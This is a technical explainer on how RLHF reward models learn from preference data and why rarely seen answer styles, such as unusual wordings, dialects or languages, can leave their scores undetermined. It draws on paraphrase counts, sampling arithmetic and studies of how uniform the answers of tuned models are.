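# Rare answer styles in preference data and the errors of reward models

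## Reward models, preference data and answer styles

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how good the answer is. Chatbot developers train it on preference data, which records which of two or more answers to a prompt a person or another model judged better. They then use its scores to train the chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an everyday question, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

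The same advice can be given in an enormous number of wordings, formats, dialects and languages. Preference data contain only some of these, and most of those appear rarely. A reward model may therefore score the answers in its data accurately and still give a high score to bad advice in an unusual style.

### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into the three steps OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first take a language model that continues text and fine-tune it on questions with answers until it answers questions reliably. Next they collect preference data and train the reward model. In the last step, the chatbot, now called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring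 answers more probable.

The procedure for collecting preference data is simple but expensive. An annotator sees a prompt and, usually, two candidate answers, and picks the better one. Some interfaces also record how strong the preference is. One that Anthropic used in its early work had an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each judgement to which answer was preferred before training on it.

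As Lambert points out, a label of this kind shows only that the chosen answer is better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that annotators work under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false. For mathematics or code, developers can often avoid these problems by checking the answer automatically, but no such checker exists for most advice.

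Developers usually build a reward model from a copy of the language model, adding a small layer that turns the model's internal representation of the whole text into a single score, the learned reward. The reward model will score any text, but the score does not show whether an answer resembles thousands in the training data or none of them.

There are two common ways to use the scores. One is the reinforcement learning of the third step, normally with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's answer probabilities move away from those of its starting model. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers from it and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) use notation that separates two averages. The training error of the reward model is an average over the data distribution,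 meaning the probabilities with which prompts and answers enter the preference data. The quality of a policy is an average over the answers that policy produces. These two sets of answers overlap but can differ.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores:

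P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a and b are answers to the same prompt and r is the score. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the wider the gap, the more predictable the choice. Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all the pairs:

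loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose a user has forgotten to take a tablet and asks whether to take two next time. Answer a advises against it and answer b recommends it. The reward model scores a at 1.5 and b at −0.5. The gap is 2, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers a is sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. If the annotator did prefer a, the loss on this pair is 0.13. If the annotator preferred b, the loss is 2.13, and training will push the two scores towards each other. If 88 out of 100 annotators prefer a, the average loss is lowest at a gap of ln(88/12), which is almost exactly 2.

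The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores, so scores of 11.5 and 9.5 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 0. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt therefore changes no predictions, and a score means nothing in isolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, and its training as logistic regression on reward differences.

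### Content and style

An answer can be written as a pair (c, s). The content c is the information or advice in the answer. The style s is the wording, register, format, dialect or language used to express that content. For example, "Don't double up, just carry on as normal" and "A double dose is inadvisable; please resume the usual schedule" have the same c but a different s.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, drew much the same line for another reason. They wanted to measure how unsure a language model is of its answer, and a model that wavers between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not unsure of anything that matters. So they put two answers into one class when each implies the other in the context of the question, and they gave the class the summed probability of its members. In their illustration "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, which makes 0.9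 for the meaning. In the pair notation, the share of a content is the sum of the shares of all its styles:

p(c) = sum over s of p(c, s)

A classifier can do this sorting automatically, at least for short answers. When the researchers checked their classifier by hand on 300 answers, its accuracy was 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. These were answers to trivia questions, and a longer answer, such as a page of medical advice, would be much harder to sort.

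The pair notation also makes it possible to hold a style fixed while the content changes. RM-Bench, a test for reward models that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes, does this on a small scale. It starts with pairs of a better and a worse answer, both detailed and formatted with headings and lists. A language model rewrites each answer in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Every version of the better answer is then paired with every version of the worse one, which gives nine pairings. In the easy pairings the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and in the hard pairings the worse answer is. A reward model that scores answers by their content should do well on both kinds, while one that scores them by length or formatting will do well on the easy pairings and badly on the hard ones.

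(The short version of an answer probably leaves something out, so the content shifts a little along with the style. Clean separations of the two are rare.)

### A reward that ignores style

The true reward is the score an answer deserves by the standard the developers intend. Xu and colleagues use the term for the score behind the annotators' choices, which comes to the same thing only if the annotators apply that standard faithfully. Write the true reward as r*. The idealisation behind much of the reasoning about rare styles is that r* depends on content alone:

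r*(c, s) = r*(c) for every style s

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) states a similar idea as a requirement on reward models: an ideal one should give similar scores to two inputs with the same meaning. If the idealisation held and annotators judged by r*, they would pick each of two styles of the same advice half the time. But real annotators prefer some styles to others. If 60% of them pick the friendlier of two equally wrong answers, the best-fitting reward model scores that answer higher by ln(60/40), about 0.4, although both deserve the same score.

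Taken literally, however, the idealisation is false, even in ordinary cases. Readers care about length, clarity, tone and language, often with good reason. An answer in Finnish is useless to someone who can't read Finnish. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A brusque reply and a warm one can both recommend a practice run and some rest, but few people would call them equally good. He argues more generally that style is closely tied to the information itself.

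Much evidence shows that style affects which answers people choose, but it is harder to tell how much of this effect the true reward should reflect. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which draws on comparisons by users of a chat application, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and formatting to a Bradley-Terry analysis of votes on a public comparison site. Length was the dominant style factor, and the ranking of the chatbots changed once the analysis controlled for it.

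Neither finding shows that people like length for its own sake. Both analyses are observational, and Li and colleagues note that a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. But Scale AI also found that users favoured answers that took longer to load, and the delay itself is unlikely to have made any answer better. Scale AI's researchers suspect that people associate the wait with deeper thought, although some unmeasured factor could explain the preference. Votes mix sound judgements about style with habits, so a developer cannot infer the true reward directly from them.

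Treating all influence of style as an error does not work either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports a result by Bu and colleagues on two methods that weakened the link between answer length and reward score. Both methods also lowered the reward models' overall accuracy and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts for which annotators favour the longer answer.

Sometimes the user's request determines which style is best. In the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), a language model writes a separate request for each of four answers in different styles, so that each answer is the best of the four for its own request. To the extent that the answers share their content, a reward that ignored style could pick the best one no more often than chance.

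The idealisation that styles are "equally good" therefore holds only within a group of styles that serve the reader equally well. Within such a group, r* is the same for two answers with the same content, so any difference between their learned rewards is an error. Between groups, a difference may be correct. Deciding which styles belong in the same group takes judgement. Wu and colleagues met this difficulty even with trivial changes such as putting quotation marks around an answer, which doesn't alter its meaning but looks odd and might justify a lower score. They therefore made the same change to both answers in a pair and checked whether the reward model still ranked them in the same order.

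### The missed dose

The question about the forgotten tablet is a useful running example because the content is clearly wrong and style does little to redeem it. The general advice in the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Advising on missed or delayed doses of medicines* is never to take a double dose to make up for a forgotten one, unless a prescriber has advised it. Some medicines, such as contraceptive pills, have their own rules about missed doses, so the example assumes an ordinary once-a-day tablet and a user with no special instructions from a prescriber.

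The user asks whether to take two tablets to catch up, and the wrong advice is "yes". Suppose this advice can come in 1,000 styles. It can be curt or chatty, use bullet points, or be written in a regional dialect or another language that the user reads fluently. "Yes, but ring your pharmacist first" is not among them, because the extra instruction changes the content. The example assumes that all 1,000 styles are equally clear and persuasive, and that r* gives them all the same low score. Among real answers, a confident "yes" can be more dangerous than a mumbled one, since the user is more likely to act on it.

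Suppose also that 30% of the answers to this question in the data distribution give wrong advice and the rest give correct advice. Annotators therefore see wrong advice often, and they usually reject it. But the wrong answers are spread across all 1,000 styles, so a particular style may make up a tiny share of them or never appear in the sample that the developers collect.

Preference data may not determine how a reward model scores the wrong advice in a style that the data hardly contain. If the model has learned to mark down the advice itself, it will give the rare style a low score too. If it has instead learned to mark down the usual wordings of the advice, its score for an unusual wording could be almost anything. Comparisons between common styles may fit both possibilities equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a scalar score that a network infers from such comparisons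 as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. Coverage is how well the data distribution represents the answers on which the reward model will be used.

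## How many phrasings one answer has, and how small a share each can get

In the missed-dose example, the wrong advice comes in 1,000 styles. Even a single real sentence can be worded in many more ways than that. The best counts come from research on machine translation, where every correct translation of a sentence is another way of expressing the same content.

### Counting translations

Programs that grade machine translation usually compare the output with one or a few human translations, so they mark down a good translation that uses other words. To avoid this, Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, asked annotators to supply as many correct English translations of each sentence as they could. A grading program could then find the closest one and count the edits between it and the output.

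The annotators stored alternatives for a short phrase on a card and built larger cards out of smaller ones, rather than typing whole sentences. One of the researchers' examples is the Spanish phrase "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi". Suppose one card holds five versions of "primer ministro", among them "prime minister", "premier" and "head of government". A second holds "Italian", and a third holds the name with and without "Silvio". A larger card puts the country before or after the office, as in "the Italian premier" and "the premier of Italy", which makes 2 × 5 = 10 phrases. The top card joins these phrases to the name in three ways, so the annotator's 13 entries produce 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 versions.

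Each independent choice in a sentence multiplies the number of possible wordings. A sentence with ten such choices and five options for each has 5^10 wordings, or nearly ten million.

Dreyer and Marcu collected networks of this kind for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, 24 words long on average. These are the median numbers of English translations per sentence:

| Networks | From Arabic | From Chinese |
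|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 1.5 million | 5.2 million |
| Two annotators, pooled | 47 million | 110 million |
| All annotators, pooled | 21 billion | 26 billion |
| All annotators, phrases mixed | 210 billion | 850 billion |

Pooling keeps every sentence that at least one annotator's network contains. Mixing also joins one annotator's wording of a phrase to another annotator's wording of the next, provided that their networks for a phrase share at least one wording. Mixing produced "the approval level was practically zero" from two networks that both lacked it. Only mixing takes the count above 100 billion, and an algorithm rather than an annotator assembled the extra sentences.

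The totals also depend on the annotators' native language and the text they start from. Native speakers of Arabic who worked from the original produced a median of 770,000 translations per sentence, while native speakers of English who started from a good translation, with three others for inspiration, produced 590 million. The corresponding figures for Chinese were 100,000 and 7.8 billion.

Some of the sentences in the networks are bad English. The researchers showed three English speakers 1,836 sentences from the networks, and 90% of the sentences were judged grammatical by at least one of them. That is a lenient test, and it covered only the sentences closest to real human or machine translations, so the rate might have been lower for sentences picked at random.

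However, the networks still lacked translations that other people had produced independently and without special effort, even though an annotator had two hours and a tool for multiplying phrases. On average, such a translation differed from the nearest sentence in the network by about 19 edits per 100 words for Arabic and 34 for Chinese. Around half of these edits were minor, such as an optional "the", "this" in place of "that", or another spelling of a name.

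Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, tried the same thing with Czech, which has freer word order and many more word endings than English. Six translators worked on 50 news sentences and spent at most two hours on each. The resulting dataset, *Many Czech References for 50 Sentences Selected from WMT11 Data* (2013), contains 15,431,447 translations, or about 300,000 per sentence. Many look quite different from one another. The researchers sampled pairs of translations of each sentence and scored how similar their spelling was, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The least similar sampled pair for each sentence scored 0.24 on average.

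Two translators worked separately on 25 of the sentences, and on average only 4.4% of their combined translations appeared in both sets. The overlap can be this low even if they agreed on most phrases, because small differences multiply across a sentence. If two translators each list the same number of options at ten places in a sentence, and 78% of the options at each place match, about 4.4% of their combined translations will appear in both sets.

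### Whether two phrasings ever mean the same

All these counts assume that the translations of a sentence are equivalent. Bojar and colleagues admit that their notion of equivalence isn't strict. For example, they treat a city council approving a "regulation", a "directive" or a "decree" as equivalent because a translator might reasonably pick any of the three, although a lawyer might object.

Many linguists would object too. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) uses the term "quasi-paraphrase" for sentences that mean approximately the same thing. It counts "their buses seat 40 students each" and "their buses cram in 40 students each" as a pair, even though the second implies a complaint. The paper lists 25 operations that produce quasi-paraphrases, from swapping synonyms to changing the tense. Two annotators judged examples of each operation and accepted 95% of the synonym swaps,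 but only 30% of the sentences that replaced a person with the machine the person operates, as in "the pilot took off" and "the plane took off".

Even a paraphrase that seems harmless can change the meaning. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of how to compare language models across languages, gives the example of "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?". The second may be a question about whether a board is available.

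Some linguists make this a general principle. In 1995 Adele Goldberg proposed that two constructions with different syntax must differ in meaning or in use. Leclercq and Morin (2023), in *No equivalence*, defend a revised version against several critics. Among these critics, Kinsey and colleagues compared sentences such as "I think that the sky is blue" and "I think the sky is blue". They tested for two differences that linguists had proposed, in emotional engagement and in distance in time, and found neither. Leclercq and Morin answer that other differences remain, since "that" is more typical of formal writing. Laporte and colleagues sorted 16 sentence patterns by function and found that some patterns shared a function. Leclercq and Morin point out that the scheme had only eight functions, so some overlap was inevitable.

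Both replies are fair, but they make the principle hard to refute, because a defender can always suggest an untested difference. Kinsey and colleagues thought the burden of proof should lie with those who claim a difference.

Counting the styles of an answer doesn't require settling this dispute. In *The principle of no equivalence*, Leclercq, Morin and Pijpops (2025) separate three kinds of difference. A semantic difference affects when a sentence is true. For example, "Tom spread the bread with butter" implies that he covered all of it, while "Tom spread butter on the bread" may leave part of it bare. Pragmatic differences include what a speaker suggests without stating it. "She was able to meet his family" suggests that she did meet them, while "she could meet his family" leaves that open. Social differences concern what a form reveals about the speaker and the setting, such as class or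 formality.

A purely social difference does not change the content of an answer, so it is a difference of style. A semantic difference often changes the content, and a pragmatic difference may or may not. "Take two tonight" and "Two tonight will sort you out" differ in tone, but the recommended dose is the same. "You might take two tonight" is a weaker recommendation, and a careful annotator could treat it as different advice.

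A stricter standard would therefore shorten the list of equivalent wordings, but a huge number would remain. If a strict judge rejected half of the options at each of ten places in a sentence, the total would fall by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000, and 21 billion translations would become roughly 20 million. The linguists' objection is a stronger argument against the idea that all of these wordings deserve exactly the same score, which is why the dose example has to assume that they do.

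### From wordings to styles

Twenty billion wordings fall into far fewer styles, because each style includes many wordings. Two answers that differ only in using "this" or "that" have the same register, format and language, and a reward model can score both correctly without having been trained on both. The number of styles depends on which features define them.

A few features are enough to produce thousands of styles. The *RMGAP* benchmark describes answers by their formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each, which gives 5^5 = 3,125 profiles. With ten languages, there would be 31,250. Not all of these are usable for a given piece of advice. Hardly anyone writes in a highly formal but fragmented way, and a terse answer may have to leave out something that a verbose one includes. Even so, 1,000 is a modest estimate of the number of styles for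 the advice to take a double dose.

### The counting argument

Suppose that N styles express the same content and that together they have probability m in the data distribution. However the probability is divided among them,

smallest share ≤ m / N

If every style had a share above m/N, the N shares would add up to more than m. A similar argument limits the number of common styles. Choose any threshold t above zero. Then

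number of styles with share t or more ≤ m / t

If k styles each have a share of at least t, together they have at least k × t of the probability, and k × t cannot exceed m.

In the dose example, m is 0.3 and N is 1,000. At least one style of the wrong advice therefore has a share of at most 0.0003, which is three answers in 10,000. At most 0.3/0.001 = 300 styles can have a share of 0.001 or more, so at least 700 have a smaller share.

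These limits hold for every distribution. The table shows them for four very different distributions, each of which divides a probability of 0.3 among 1,000 styles.

| How the styles divide the probability | Largest share | Smallest share | Styles below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1,000 |
| One style has 0.2, the rest divide 0.1 equally | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 999 |
| In proportion to 1/rank | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 960 |
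| 300 styles have 0.001 each, the rest have none | 0.001 | 0 | 700 |

Balancing the data can make some styles less rare, but it can't make them all common. An equal division gives the rarest style its largest possible share, but leaves all 1,000 styles below 0.001. A developer could bring at most 300 styles up to 0.001, and only by giving the other 700 nothing.

The limits are tighter when the content is rare. If only 3% of the answers gave the wrong advice, m would be 0.03, at least one style would have a share of at most 0.00003, and no more than 30 styles could reach 0.001. The same arithmetic applies to correct advice, so with m = 0.7 and 1,000 styles, at least 300 of its styles have shares below 0.001.

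Matched comparisons are rarer still. The pair of answers that best separates content from style has wrong advice and correct advice in the same style. Suppose that both kinds of advice are spread equally over the same 1,000 styles and that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. A given style then supplies such a pair with probability 2 × 0.0003 × 0.0007, or about once in 2.4 million comparisons. Matched pairs in any of the 1,000 styles turn up about once in 2,400. (If the two answers come from the same chatbot, their styles are more likely to match, and matched pairs will be more common.)

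All of these numbers depend on how finely the analyst divides the styles. If the 1,000 styles were merged into ten broad ones, each could have a share of 0.03. If each of the 1,000 were split into ten, some style would have a share of at most 0.00003. The answers in the data would be the same in both cases. A small share matters only if the reward model treats the style differently from similar, more common styles, and the counting argument doesn't establish whether it does. But a small share does limit how much an error on the style can add to the average training error.

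### Styles missing from a sample

Developers only ever collect a sample from the data distribution. Suppose that a style has share p and that the sample consists of n independent draws. Each draw misses the style with probability 1 − p, so

P(style absent from the sample) = (1 − p)^n

If a style has probability p = 0.0003 per draw, it appears n × p = 3 times on average in n = 10,000 draws, but there is about a 5% chance that it never appears. With p = 0.00003, the average is 0.3 and the chance that it never appears is 74%. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a style at least once, which is 10,000 draws for the more common of these two styles and 100,000 for the rarer one.

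If each of the 1,000 styles has share 0.0003, each has a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000, so the sample will miss about 50 of them on average. It takes about 33,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. Under the 1/rank distribution, a sample of 10,000 will miss about 390 styles, even though the most common one appears around 400 times.

These are generous assumptions. In the example, the n draws are all answers to one question about a missed dose, and a developer is unlikely to collect 10,000 of those. With 100 answers, a style with share 0.0003 is absent 97% of the time. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from the same style in answers to other questions, but only to the extent that what it learns carries over to this one.

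Assuming that answers are independent can also overstate the number of styles. Answers from the same chatbot tend to resemble one another, so 10,000 of them may contain far fewer styles than 10,000 independent draws would.

### Estimating what the sample missed

The absence formula requires the share p, which developers don't know. There is, however, a simple way to estimate the total share of all the styles that a sample has missed. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

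estimated probability of the unseen = (number of styles seen exactly once) / n

If many styles appear only once in a sample, collecting more answers would probably reveal new ones, but if every style appears dozens of times, the sample probably includes nearly all of them.

The formula follows from the probability of seeing a style exactly once. For a style with share p, that probability in n draws is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because any one of the n draws can produce the style and the rest must not. Summing over all styles gives the expected number seen once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected total share of the styles missing from a sample of n − 1 draws. The estimate is therefore right on average, except that it applies to a sample of n − 1 draws instead of n.

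In the dose example with equal shares, about 149 styles of the wrong advice appear exactly once in a sample of 10,000 answers. The estimated combined share of the missing styles is therefore 149/10,000, or 1.5% of all answers to the question. This matches the true figure, since about 50 styles are missing and each has a share of 0.0003. Under the 1/rank distribution, about 281 styles appear once, and the estimate is 2.8%.

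The estimate covers the total probability of the missing styles, but it does not identify or count them. In the last row of the table, 300 styles each have a share of 0.001 and appear about ten times in the sample, so almost none appears just once. The estimate is correctly close to zero, because further draws from the same distribution would turn up almost nothing new. But 700 styles are missing, and a low Good-Turing estimate does not mean that a policy will avoid them, because the estimate describes only the distribution that produced the data.

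The estimate also depends on the choice of categories. If a developer treats every distinct text as its own category, the estimate comes out close to n/n = 1, because long answers almost never repeat word for word and nearly every text appears once. Practically every answer that a reward model scores after training is therefore a new string. Reward models would be useless if that alone were enough to cause errors, so novelty matters only when an answer is new in some respect that changes its score.

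### Surface form competition

The same arithmetic applies to the probabilities that language models assign to text. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. The usual method was to pick the option the model gave the highest probability. But a language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including correct answers that aren't among the options.

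One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but "bathtub" is a more common way to say much the same thing and takes up probability that "whirlpool bath" might have had. In another example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it prefers "Canada" when the other option is written "U.S. of A." The model still puts more probability on the United States in total, but it divides that probability among many names, and "U.S. of A." is a rare one.

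In the notation for content and style, the method compares single values of p(c, s) when it should compare the sums p(c). Computing the sums would require a list of every synonym, so Holtzman and colleagues instead divided the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This removes the penalty on options that are rare in every context. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but it fell from 57.6% to 53.5% on a test of sentence completion.

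More recent work still accounts for the problem. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) keeps the format of prompts and answers consistent. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups continuations with the same meaning into one state and separately tracks the probability that falls outside all the chosen meanings.

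Rarity is a harder problem in preference data, because no correction can supply an annotator's judgement of an answer that is not in the data. With a language model, a researcher can compute the probability of any string, however rare, and then correct for its rarity.

Small shares for single wordings don't always lead to wrong answers, though. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed that competition between wordings can't change the result when the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if every one of those strings meant "puddle", that meaning would total only 0.45, which is less than 0.55.

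Wiegreffe and colleagues then reduced the competition by putting the options into the prompt and adding worked examples. With two examples, competition could have changed the choices of models tuned to follow instructions in at most 5% of cases. Yet accuracy fell substantially for some models trained only to predict the next token, even though they now put more of their probability on the listed options. Dividing by a neutral probability also generally lowered accuracy for models that benefited from seeing the options. Some of the gains that Holtzman and colleagues attributed to surface form competition may therefore have had another cause.

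## How preference datasets come to favour a few styles

By the counting argument, at least 700 of the 1,000 styles of the wrong advice have shares below 0.001. Which styles are this rare depends on how developers build the dataset. They collect prompts and candidate answers, discard some of the pairs, and have people or language models pick the better answer in the rest. Collecting and discarding can keep a style out of the data altogether. Picking can leave a style in the data but make it lose regularly, which affects the reward model differently.

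### Candidate answers from tuned models

Candidate answers usually come from chatbots, which developers have already tuned to answer in a certain way. Many datasets use several chatbots for more variety. *COIG-P* (2025), which documents a Chinese dataset of about a million comparisons, warns that a single model can give monotonous answers. Its developers therefore used 15 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Qwen2-72B.

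Adding models may bring less variety than their number suggests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. A similarity of 1 means two lists point in exactly the same direction. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

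When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 0.8 is a poor threshold for repetition. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look more alike than answers to unrelated requests. A fairer comparison is with pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one answer that likens time to a river and another that likens it to a thief. The researchers sorted answers from the original study by idea, once with a language model that read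 the texts and once by clustering the embeddings. Among pairs with different ideas, 20% passed the threshold when the language model did the sorting and 32% when clustering was used.

Part of the original effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61% of same-request pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 more recent models and again found an average similarity within a model of about 0.8. A river appeared in 80.5% of these models' metaphors about time.

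It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers, since human writers have long favoured the river too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers crowdworkers submitted.

These similarity scores also measure style poorly. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. A model's usual style therefore hardly affects the scores, at least when the topics differ, and the Hivemind results mostly concern what the answers are about.

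*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) comes closer to measuring wording. It followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the untuned base model through each stage of training. Each version wrote stories for the same ten prompts, and the study used an untuned model from the other family to measure how surprising the tokens were on average. Stories from the tuned models were less surprising than those from their base models, by 7 to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25% for Zephyr. Predictability depends on plot as well as wording, so this is not a pure measure of style either. Nearly all of the drop came when the models were trained to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. A developer who samples from a tuned model is therefore likely to get more predictable prose than the base model would have written.

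Models also repeat the same content. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times each for a proof that there are infinitely many primes. The models gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 other proofs or variants. When asked for a famous physicist, the models named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list in 100 answers.

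Tuning does not always make a model's answers less varied than people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question coincide, and divided the rate for a model by the rate for people. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers coincide more often than people's. On survey questions, three of four tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the similarity of the programs' structures, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from above and below. A developer with a varied collection of human answers could use it to broaden the candidate answers, but such collections are missing for unusual styles.

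### The Community Alignment study

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of how a narrow range of candidate answers affects preference data. It examines the values that answers express. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, a chatbot can offer the comfort of faith or observe that healing takes time. Some users will prefer the first answer and some the second, but a dataset can record this only if annotators see both.

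The researchers used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and each participant saw 20 of them. Each prompt came with four short answers. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. People within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, while the five countries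 resembled one another.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o classify the values in their answers. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This left out most participants, since only 41% scored at or above the models' lowest score on each dimension.

Annotators rarely see more than four answers to a prompt, so the researchers checked how often a set of four contained each value. On average across the models, 15% of the sets had at least one answer with traditional values, and 30% had at least one with survival values. The absence formula from the previous section gives a sense of how rare such answers must be. If each answer expressed traditional values with the same probability q, then 1 − (1 − q)^4 = 0.15, which makes q about 4%. For survival values it is about 8.5%. (The probability surely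 varies between prompts and models, so these are only rough figures.)

Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably help. Asking a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" did. The model writes all four answers together, so once it has written a secular answer, another secular one becomes less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling. The method raised the proportion of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and of sets with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, although the request mentioned neither value.

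### What training can learn from narrow candidates

The researchers used PRISM to test whether the missing answers matter for training. PRISM is a dataset of conversations in which 1,500 annotators with varied backgrounds compared answers from 21 models. The researchers made three versions of it with the same prompts: one with the original answers, one with answers sampled independently from Llama-3.3-70B, and one with answers that Llama wrote by negatively correlated sampling. A judge based on GPT-4o then picked the answer in each pair that better expressed a chosen kind of value, such as traditional values.

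The researchers used each version to steer two Llama models towards the chosen value, by four methods:

- putting ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model
- a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge supplies the reward.

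When answers were sampled independently, all four methods failed on both versions. The fine-tuned models beat the originals in only about half of the judge's comparisons, no better than chance. With negatively correlated answers, they won 70 to 90%. Deliberately varied answers from one model produced more useful data than independent answers from 21 models.

The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which independent sampling supplies in abundance. This is less odd than it looks. An annotator who chooses between two secular answers gives no sign of whether a religious one would have been better or worse. The same holds for style. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a part for content and a part for style:

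r(c, s) = u(c) + v(s)

If two answers share the style s, v(s) cancels and the difference between their scores is u(c1) − u(c2). A reward model can therefore learn a good deal about content from a dataset with only one style, but the dataset does not determine the style's score.

One limit of the experiment is that the same judge labelled the data and graded the results. This is reasonable for comparing sets of candidates, since the judge's errors affect every version, but the results do not show how well the models would have learned from human choices. On a small test set, the judge agreed with hand labels 86% of the time for the traditional and secular-rational dimension and 78% for the other dimension. None of the four methods used a reward model trained on the pairs, although such a model would have learned from the same uninformative comparisons.

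More importantly, the study measured values, which only partly overlap with style. An answer that recommends prayer and one that recommends patience, for example, differ in content. The low coverage of traditional values therefore doesn't establish that informal or regional styles are equally scarce. But annotators can compare only the answers that the models produce, and this limit applies to styles as well as values.

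A change of style sometimes changes the values expressed too. When the prompts were in Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values. In introducing Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B praised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but in Hindi it emphasised the time Wikipedia saves and the economic barriers it removes. A developer who adds Hindi prompts to get the same answers in another language may get answers that express different values.

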